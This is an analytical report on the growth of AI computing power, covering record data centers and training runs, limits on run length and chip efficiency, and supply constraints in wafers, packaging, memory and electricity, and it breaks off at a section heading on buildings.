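The largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

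Epoch AI estimates the size of most sites from their electricity supply. Analysts use satellite images, building permits and company statements to estimate how much power a site can draw, then calculate how much computing that power would support with the chips its owner mostly uses. They expect the true size of a record-holding site to be within a factor of 1.3 of their estimate 80 percent of the time.

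The record rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in August 2024 to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. xAI, Amazon and Microsoft held it in between. A line fitted to ten successive records gives growth of 3.3 times a year, which matches the outdated estimate for chip sales, but the two figures are unrelated.

The fitted growth rate is uncertain because it rests on only ten record-setting sites, and a site is more likely to look like a record if analysts have overestimated its size. To gauge the effect, Epoch AI randomly altered the sizes and dates a thousand times, reselecting the records and refitting the line each time. The growth rate mostly fell between 2.3 and 5.1. Epoch AI calls this range an illustration rather than a true confidence interval.

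On the fitted line, the record would be about 1.3 million in early November 2026, so Colossus 2 is slightly ahead of the trend. But Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would mean growth of only 2.2 times a year from now until then. Epoch AI describes this as a return to trend, but the fitted line would be at about 5 million by then.

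The largest sites are approaching one gigawatt of power, roughly what a million American homes use. Ranking sites by electrical power can give a different order than ranking them by computing power, because some chips need much more electricity for the same work. Based on Epoch AI's sales table, Amazon's Trainium2 chips draw about 740 watts per H100-equivalent and Google's TPUv7 about 410. Switching from Trainium2 to TPUv7 could nearly double a site's computing power on the same electricity supply.

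A site's size only roughly limits how large a training run can be. Several companies may share a building, as SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor do at Colossus 2. Developers can also link several sites for one run, though this is still uncommon.

### The largest training runs

Developers now rarely publish how much compute they used for training. Epoch AI uses a developer's own figure when there is one, and otherwise estimates the total from the hardware or from the model's size and training data. When those are missing too, it looks for indirect evidence. For example, to find models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it searched public rankings for models that scored at least as well as ones known to have passed that level. A model's score is weaker evidence, since better algorithms can produce the same score with less compute.

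Epoch AI also counts every operation equally, whatever the number format, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains, so some of the fivefold growth comes from the move to shorter, faster formats.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI data that Our World in Data reported in December. The highest estimate for a known training run had been Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

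The hardware makes this estimate plausible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. These were Blackwell chips, which perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If OpenAI used 100,000 of them at 40 percent of peak speed, training would have taken about 109 days, which is within the usual range of two to four months. With 8-bit numbers, it would have taken about half as long.

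GPT-6 Astra probably used more compute than Grok 4, but the estimates are too close to be sure. They differ by a factor of 1.9, and two reasonable methods of estimating the same run can differ by a factor of two.

Either way, the record is far behind the trend of fivefold growth a year. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, fourteen months before GPT-6 Astra. Over that time, the trend would have raised the record 6.5-fold, to about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The record actually grew about 1.7-fold a year.

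One possible explanation is that developers have done larger runs without outsiders knowing their size. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The seven largest known runs all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, and none to Anthropic, which has some of the strongest models. Epoch AI warns that its data on closed models (those whose developers keep the details private) is limited after early 2025.

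Companies may also have chosen to use their chips for other things. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, they were reportedly getting too little benefit in late 2024 from enlarging pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 then disappointed many people in February 2025. A shortage of chips is a less likely explanation, at least for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

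The fivefold rate is well supported from 2020 to early 2025 and doubtful since. One slow year does not show that the trend is over, because records also stalled between AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and GPT-3 in 2020 before growing fivefold a year. OpenAI plans to have 400,000 chips online, and a run on four times as many chips of the same kind, for the same length of time, would use about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The trend reached that level around October 2026, so even this run would be behind the trend.

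Here too, the rate depends on which models and years one includes. For all notable models since 2010, Our World in Data reports that training compute grew 4.3-fold a year. Over ten years, that rate would multiply compute by about 2 million, compared with nearly 10 million at the fivefold rate.

### How long a training run can usefully last

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. It finds that frontier runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020.

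There is an economic limit to this, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and better algorithms. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts *d* years before that date, it gets *d* years of computing, but with chips and methods that are *d* years old by the end. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of e^*g* a year, the value of the run is proportional to

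*d* × e^(−*gd*)

This is largest when *d* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance improves 1.35-fold. Then *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A company planning a longer run would do better to start later.

The best length for a training run depends mostly on algorithmic progress, which forecasters have found hard to measure. It is 12 months if algorithms improve only twofold a year, and less than 6 months if they improve sixfold. Epoch AI's interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The model also assumes that a company cannot change its methods or replace its chips partway through a run. Epoch AI thinks engineers can add newly bought chips during training, so it leaves growing budgets out of the calculation.

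At the current rate, frontier runs would reach the limit in about May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5. To keep up the old rate, developers would have to add chips faster.

### What share of the supply one run can take

At the current growth rates of 5 and 2.5 times a year, the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year:

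share after *t* years = starting share × (5 / 2.5)^*t* = starting share × 2^*t*

If the share of the supply that a run needs doubles every year, a run that starts with 1 percent would reach 100 percent, the most any run can use, after log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 years.

One percent is a realistic starting share. GPT-6 Astra's 250,000 H100-equivalents were a little over 1 percent of the total sold by the end of 2025. But a run uses its chips for only part of the year. If this one took 109 days, it used about 0.4 percent of the work that all the chips sold by then could do in a year, and the limit would be about eight years away. Halving the starting share delays the limit by only one year.

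The growth rates matter more. Epoch AI's interval for the growth of training compute runs from 4 to 6 times a year. A training run that starts at 1 percent of the supply would need all of it after 9.8 years at the low end of that interval and after 5.3 years at the high end.

In practice the limit would come sooner. Many companies own the world's chips, and they need most of them to serve users and run experiments. If no training run can use more than 10 percent of the supply, a share that starts at 1 percent reaches that limit in 3.3 years. After that, training compute can grow only as fast as the supply, unless developers train for longer, and the nine-month limit leaves little room for that. A forecast that extends fivefold growth for a decade is therefore almost certainly wrong, unless chip production speeds up enormously.

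The recent slowdown in record runs came well before any such limit, so the calculation does not explain it. But the slowdown delays the limit, because while the largest run grows by only 1.7 times a year, its share of the supply shrinks.

### How much of the world's compute leading developers use

Leading AI companies can also increase their compute for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta.

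The estimate is best for OpenAI, which has published the power capacity of its data centers. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the specifications of the chips OpenAI probably had. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, faster than its power capacity, because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

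Its estimated share of the world total was 10 to 15 percent, depending mainly on the assumed delay before chips are installed. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million H100-equivalents, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

Google and Meta are harder to judge. Together they own about a third of the world's AI compute, but Google rents much of its share to customers, and both use many chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements people see. Epoch AI roughly guesses that the two companies' frontier laboratories get about half of their compute. The rest of the world's AI compute probably goes mostly to smaller developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and fields such as biology and robotics.

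OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has been growing faster than the industry's as a whole, so their share is rising. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five.

The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, but it was still catching up with the boom in sales. If sales keep growing by 2.5 times a year, the stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. In that case the two companies would double their share in about eighteen months and reach 80 percent in three years. Well before then, they would have to outbid Google, Meta and everyone else for chips, which would probably slow them down. Once their share stops rising, their computing power can grow no faster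 than the world's.

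## Estimating how much better chips can still get

The world's supply of computing power grows with spending and with price-performance, which Epoch AI estimates has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023. How long this rate can last depends on where the gains come from, because engineers can repeat some improvements many times but can make others only once.

### Where the gains have come from

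The 49 percent figure is an average of growth that comes in sudden jumps. From the start of 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the money went to H100s, computing speed per dollar rose by only about 6 percent a year. It then began roughly doubling every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The series covers twelve quarters and only one large change of chip generation, so a forecaster using only the data up to mid-2024 would have seen almost no progress.

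However, a longer comparison gives the same rate. The GB300, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia began selling in 2025, has about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. It therefore offers 37 times the performance per dollar, an improvement of 49 percent a year over nine years.

Nvidia lists 15.3 billion transistors for the P100 and 208 billion for Blackwell, a factor of about 14. The increase came partly from smaller transistors and partly from joining two large pieces of silicon in one chip. The other factor of about 15 came mostly from using transistors better, especially in circuits built to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of the work in AI.

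Shrinking transistors is the classic example of a gain that can be repeated. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 50 years, the pace Moore forecast in 1975.

Specializing circuits can improve chips only so much. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation per clock cycle. They think at least a third of these serve 16-bit arithmetic, while a bare multiplier needs only about 4,800. A chip with no overhead would therefore be about ten times better, but it could only multiply, and designers could make this gain only once.

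Shorter number formats are also running out, since two more halvings from 4 bits would leave a single bit. Epoch AI's series excludes the gain from shorter formats because it multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that halves the bits and doubles its speed gets the same score. Developers who switched to shorter formats gained more than 49 percent a year, but they cannot count on that extra gain again.

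Manufacturers can also put more silicon in one package. They measure package size in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area a printing machine can expose at once. TSMC (2026), the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, now produces packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 14 for 2028 and 40 for 2029. Bigger packages raise the speed of a "chip" much more than the speed per dollar, because the buyer pays for the extra silicon. Their main benefit is that data travels shorter distances.

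### What the manufacturing roadmaps promise

The Belgian research institute imec publishes a roadmap that chip makers use to coordinate their plans. It gives chip generations names such as N2, for "2 nanometres". *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that nothing on an N2 chip measures 2 nanometres. The spacing between transistor gates and the height of a standard cell, the block from which designers build circuits, are more useful than these names. Multiplying these two dimensions gives an area that shows how densely a manufacturer can pack logic. The dimensions below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

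| Generation | Expected year | Gate spacing × cell height (nm) | Density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 × 132 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 × 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 × 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 × 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 × 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 × 50 | 3.2 |

On this roadmap, density doubles about every seven years, so it grows 2.7-fold in ten years, compared with 32-fold at Moore's 1975 rate. Gate spacing barely shrinks, so nearly all the gain comes from shorter cells. Imec expects that from about 2033 manufacturers will shorten cells by stacking the two types of transistor that every logic circuit needs, instead of placing them side by side. Stacking makes cooling harder, because more transistors give off heat in the same area.

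TSMC's nearer-term plans are consistent with imec's. TSMC (2025) promises that A14 will enter production in 2028 with over 20 percent higher density and either up to 15 percent more speed or up to 30 percent less power than N2. A13, due a year later, saves another 6 percent of area. If TSMC cut power by 30 percent every three years, its chips would do 3.3 times as much work per joule after ten years.

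Even these modest schedules may be optimistic. TSMC has delayed its A16 process to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). An older imec roadmap, reported in Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age*, scheduled A2, the generation after A3, for 2036. The 2026 version schedules it for about 2041.

### How little energy a calculation can use

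For decades, engineers lowered the voltage whenever they shrank transistors, so a denser chip got no hotter. This stopped working in the mid-2000s, because at low voltages a transistor no longer switches off properly and current leaks through it. Lowering the voltage had saved a lot of energy, since the energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. An industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects 0.6 volts, which would cut the energy needed to charge a wire by only 27 percent. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues consider 0.1 volts the lowest realistic value.

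Physics sets a much lower floor. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least

*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, as Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, calculates. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which omits the ln 2, but the difference is trivial here.) Storing a bit reliably takes ten to a hundred times more. Switching a logic gate in today's chips takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, so the floor is far away.

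A usable chip will never get close to it, because each operation switches many transistors and charges the wires between them. Ho and colleagues therefore add up two costs:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The researchers gave each quantity a range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation, and drew values from the ranges many times. Their central estimate is that conventional chips can become about 207 times as efficient as the H100, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way (roughly 40 to 1,000 times).

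The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would reach the central estimate of the physical limit in about 2043 and the low estimate in about 2037. Physical limits on energy efficiency will therefore probably not stop progress within ten years, although manufacturers may well improve efficiency more slowly than they have so far.

The estimate covers only standard digital chips. Reversible computing, which recovers energy instead of losing it as heat, could in principle exceed the estimate, as could some analog or optical designs. But Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic units. Real chips also use energy to fetch data from memory, so they may fall well short of the estimate.

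### Extending the price trend for ten years

If the computing speed a dollar buys grew 49 percent a year, it would be about 54 times as high in ten years. Denser transistors would supply a factor of 2.7 if a given area of silicon cost no more than it does today, but it will probably cost more. The remaining factor of 20 would have to come from other sources.

Lower profit margins could supply some of the improvement. At the price Google pays, its TPU v6e gives 2.6 times as much speed per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025. If competition brought every buyer the same speed per dollar, the one-time gain would equal a little over two years of the trend. Removing all the overhead that Ho and colleagues found in the H100 would give another factor of ten, though Blackwell has probably achieved part of that already. Together with the gain from density, these gains multiply to about 70.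 The trend could therefore last a decade, but only if designers and buyers achieved nearly all the one-time gains they can now identify. A factor well below 54 seems more likely than one well above it, unless engineers find a new source of improvement, as they did with matrix circuits.

Expensive memory could also hold the trend back. Epoch AI reports that high-bandwidth memory prices jumped in early 2026.

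Electricity further reduces the gain to users. At US industrial prices, running an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of its $30,000 price in 2023. If speed per dollar rose 54-fold over ten years while operations per joule, doubling every 2.7 years, rose only 13-fold, electricity would cost about 40 percent as much as the hardware. The combined cost per operation would then fall by a factor of 42 instead of 54.

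### Why faster arithmetic is not enough

Moving data takes much more energy than calculating with it. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as one calculation with it. A chip is efficient only if it does many calculations with each number it fetches.

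Speed works the same way. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a set of simple formulas for modelling AI hardware, takes the time for a task to be the longer of two:

time for arithmetic = operations ÷ usable speed

time for memory = bytes to read ÷ memory bandwidth

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and reads 8 × 10¹² bytes per second, so it must do about 310 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. If it runs a model with 70 billion parameters for a single user, it must read 140 billion bytes to produce each token. The reading takes 17.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Serving hundreds of users at once reduces this idle time, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them.

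This imbalance grew for years. From the A100 to the B200, arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold but memory bandwidth only about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Designers can avoid the problem by storing the model on the processor itself, as the chip companies Groq and Cerebras do. But Groq's chips hold only hundreds of megabytes each, so the model in the example would need hundreds of them.

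Lately manufacturers have put more effort into memory. Sharma puts the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's new Rubin chip at about 22 × 10¹² bytes per second, nearly three times the B200's, but finds no clear gain in arithmetic per joule. This fits Li's finding that capacity for running AI agents has grown faster than raw computing capacity. imec plans to build fast memory into the silicon layer beneath the processor, and by about 2041 it aims for 200 times the bandwidth per square millimetre that it expects in 2028.

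### How large a single training run can get

Training one model across many chips runs into a different limit. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and then update the parameters, and they must finish before starting the next step. Within a step, the data must also pass through the model's layers in order. Adding chips gives each one less work per step, and eventually they spend more time exchanging results than calculating.

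Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, simulated this for three-month runs. With H100s on ordinary networks, efficiency falls below 80 percent of what a single chip achieves, the paper's threshold for efficiency loss, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond that, adding chips still helps, but less. With eight times as many chips, for example, each might work at half its former efficiency, so total output would rise only fourfold.

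At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, more chips stop helping at all. Every step takes at least four short delays per block of layers, because data passes through two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size, and the authors assume 20 tokens per parameter. So

shortest training time = 80 × parameters × blocks × delay ÷ batch size

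They use 100 blocks, a delay of 9 microseconds and batches of 4 million tokens. With these values, the largest model that can be trained in three months has about 430 trillion parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter per token, training it takes 120 times the square of the parameter count, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Better networks could raise the point where efficiency falls. If every chip could communicate as fast as chips in the same server do, that point would rise to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Cutting all delays tenfold as well would raise it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this perhaps unrealistically optimistic. TSMC is starting to build optical links into chip packages and says they have a tenth of the delay of plug-in versions, but these links account for only part of the total delay.

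The batch size matters even more, because the limits grow with its square. Developers can only enlarge batches so far before the extra text in each step does little to improve the model. The authors assumed that this point rises slowly as models grow. If it rises at the faster rate reported by researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, training would stay efficient up to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The authors consider that rather optimistic, but the gap of five powers of ten between the two results shows that this input was poorly understood.

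OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 21 below the point where efficiency starts to fall. Record runs would reach that point in 2028 if they returned to fivefold annual growth, or in 2032 at the recent pace of 1.7-fold a year. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also expects runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028. Larger runs may still be possible after that. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* included communication delays among four possible constraints and still judged 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by the end of the decade.

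Cost may well become a constraint before these limits do. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars. The limits also apply only to a single run, so a company that reaches them can still use more chips for experiments and for serving users.

### More researchers for the same progress

Moore's law held for so long partly because the industry kept putting more people and money into it. Thorstad reports that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found an eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity, the rate of progress divided by the research effort behind it, between 1971 and 2014. To keep transistor counts growing at the same rate, the industry had to increase its research effort by about 7 percent every year, doubling it every ten years. Chip analysts Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) see this continuing. They write in *Interconnects Beyond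 Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in scaling, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl" despite massive research efforts.

Thorstad uses this evidence to argue against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they far exceed human intelligence. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. If ideas for better AI also get harder to find, each round of self-improvement will take more effort than the last. One slow part can also hold back the whole process. Even if engineers could speed up nine tenths of the work without limit, the whole process would be at most ten times faster.

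AI might supply the extra researchers, and Thorstad grants that it would cope better than people with the growing mass of knowledge each new researcher has to learn. But he argues that ideas run out because of the nature of the problem, so AI researchers would run out of them too.

He is probably right about that, but it matters less over ten years than over the many powers of ten he has in mind. If research productivity kept falling at the rate Bloom and colleagues found, the industry would need only about twice as much research effort ten years from now to keep progressing at the same rate, and AI could plausibly provide that.

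So far, the evidence that AI can improve chips is mostly about design. Google has used a machine-learning system called AlphaChip to arrange the components of several generations of its AI chips, although outside researchers dispute how much better it is than ordinary layout software. In 2025, Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits to remove from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming chip. Such improvements help designers use transistors better, but the remaining gains from doing so are limited. Making transistors smaller also requires experiments with materials and machines, which AI cannot speed up as easily as calculations. Imec had a plan to build a team of a few dozen people with AI and semiconductor expertise, but it was to become a major priority only in 2026. TSMC has already announced its manufacturing processes through 2029, so any large effect of AI on transistors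 will probably come after that.

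## Checking the supply of chips, memory, electricity and buildings

A better chip adds to the world's computing power only after a manufacturer mass-produces it and connects it to memory, and its owner installs it in a building with enough electricity. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Better chips account for part of this growth, because each wafer of silicon and each watt of electricity supports more computing than it did the year before. The rest depends on suppliers providing more wafers, memory, electricity and buildings, and the slowest of them limits overall growth.

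### Lithography machines and advanced wafers

Manufacturers use light to print a processor's circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that they later cut into chips. The Dutch company ASML makes most of the lithography machines that do this printing, and TSMC runs most of the factories that make the most advanced chips. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that TSMC could process about 2.2 million wafers a year at 5 and 3 nanometres.

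The four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) took only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. An AI chip designer that needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker for them. A single customer can buy most of the output of a leading-edge process, as Apple did in 2023 when it took about 90 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output.

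This slack will not last ten years if computing power keeps growing at its present rate of 2.5 times a year. Suppose each wafer yields 49 percent more computing power every year, in line with price-performance, and wafer capacity grows 20 percent a year, the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range. AI's share of wafers would then grow by a factor of 2.5 / (1.49 × 1.2), or about 1.4, each year. Starting from 11 percent in 2025, it would pass half in about 2030 and reach 100 percent in about 2032.

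Wafers were already in short supply in 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

TSMC is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026 and has nearly 20 factories under construction, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the company's October earnings call. TSMC expects to more than double its yearly 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. It is also adding factories for the older 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia's Rubin chip uses. One in southern Taiwan should start production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter, followed in 2028 by another in Taiwan and one in Japan.

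None of these factories could add to the chip supply in 2026. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimate that the wait for new lithography machines is 12 to 18 months. They estimate that upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, including installation and the time needed to get a high share of working chips from each wafer. TSMC says equipment is scarce.

### Packaging

Packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four US designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging output.

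TSMC expanded its packaging capacity quickly. It could package 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 and planned to reach 33,000 to 35,000 a year later, then to grow by 60 percent a year through 2026, which would bring it close to 90,000 by the end of that year. If each packaged wafer also holds 49 percent more computing power every year, the total computing power TSMC packages could grow 2.4-fold a year, almost exactly as fast as sales are growing.

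By late 2025, the four designers' share of packaging had fallen to between 80 and 85 percent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* still describes wafers, packaging and memory as in tight supply since 2023, so there was little spare packaging capacity in 2026, but packaging was no longer the slowest part of the supply chain.

### The memory shortage of 2026

High-bandwidth memory is a form of DRAM, the basic memory in phones and computers. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. In the second half of 2025, the four US chip designers bought nearly all of it.

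The four chip designers were able to buy more high-bandwidth memory partly because US export controls shut out Chinese buyers at the end of 2024. That gain cannot recur, and the designers already buy nearly all the supply, so they can get more only if manufacturers make more. Each chip also needs more memory than before. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200.

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of the designers' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Processor silicon stayed at 13 to 14 percent of the total, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent.

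These shares depend on component prices that outsiders have to estimate. Allowing for error in the memory cost alone, memory's share was between 48 and 56 percent at the start and between 60 and 67 percent at the end, so it clearly rose. The ranges overlap only if Epoch AI has misjudged every component's cost in the least favorable direction. But the rise alone does not measure scarcity, because it reflects more memory per chip as well as any increase in price.

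SK Hynix's accounts are more direct evidence of scarcity. In the third quarter of 2026, the company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of 80 percent, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on new capacity in all of 2026, which is about a third more than in 2025 but less than half of that quarter's profit.

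Memory makers therefore have the money to expand faster, but the market research firm IDC (2026) attributes the shortage partly to their deliberate restraint, since they put profitability ahead of volume. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI, describes their fear of another collapse if they build too much and demand then weakens.

Manufacturers can make more high-bandwidth memory immediately by using production lines that would otherwise make ordinary DRAM. All three major manufacturers have favored high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix has shifted furthest, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. This spreads the shortage to phones, PCs and game consoles, whose makers have found it harder to avoid raising prices. Increasing total memory production takes much longer, because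 a new factory needs at least two years. CSIS thinks SK Hynix's planned factories are unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines.

Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest memory manufacturers, both expect the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026. Samsung expects it to last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). SK Hynix's chief executive called 2027 the "worst year" and expects shortages until 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Masters (2026), in the Gartner analysis *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, also expects no real relief from new capacity before 2028.

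The manufacturers benefit when customers believe such forecasts. Samsung is moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, and SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Investors are less sure that demand will hold. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) described their doubts in July, and by late October SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their peak. A glut in 2028 could still follow a severe shortage in 2027, because factories that could open in 2027 had to be under way by 2025.

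An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory per H100-equivalent of computing power, and a B300 has about 114. If memory is the binding constraint and designers stay near the B300's ratio, computing power can grow only about as fast as memory output. In 2024, one analyst firm forecast that production of high-bandwidth memory would grow 45 percent a year, and SK Hynix projected 60 percent growth in demand. At those rates, the computing power sold would grow only about 1.5-fold or 1.6-fold a year. The forecasts were probably too low, since Google's chip shipments grew 2.5-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, during the shortage. But manufacturers will find it harder to sustain that growth as they run out of ordinary DRAM lines to convert.

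### Electricity

AI data centers worldwide could draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. AI hardware does roughly 40 percent more computing per watt each year. If computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year, electricity demand grows about 1.8-fold (2.5 / 1.4).

The table extends that rate for three years and uses Epoch AI's assumption that the United States has half of the world's AI capacity.

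| Year | AI power capacity at year-end (GW) | Added worldwide (GW) | Added in the US (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 54 | 24 | 12 |
| 2027 | 96 | 42 | 21 |
| 2028 | 171 | 75 | 38 |

Between 2000 and 2010, the United States added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas power a year. AI alone would need more than that in 2028.

After that, the power required soon becomes implausible. The world total would reach about 545 gigawatts at the end of 2030, while all US power stations produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023. At the end of 2035 it would be about 9,900 gigawatts. Electricity alone therefore makes ten more years of 2.5-fold growth a year very unlikely, unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far. Slower exponential growth remains possible. If power for AI grew 20 percent a year and efficiency 40 percent, computing power would grow 1.7-fold a year, or about 180-fold in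 a decade instead of 9,500-fold.

Epoch AI reported in 2024 that companies could build gas and solar plants in under two years, while transformers took up to two years to arrive. But new power stations in the US waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines took about ten years. Data center owners can avoid much of this delay by generating electricity on site or buying it from a plant next door.

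They can also afford to. A gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while a kilowatt's worth of H100s costs about $17,000. Even with carbon capture, building and running the plant would add only about 20 percent to the cost of the chips. Epoch AI expected this to rise to 40 percent by 2030, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more efficient.

Electricity does not seem to have limited chip sales in 2026. TSMC sent staff to check construction progress and power supply at US data centers, and said in October that the results were good. TSMC benefits from sounding confident, but it would also lose a lot by building factories for chips that customers could not power.

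### Buildings

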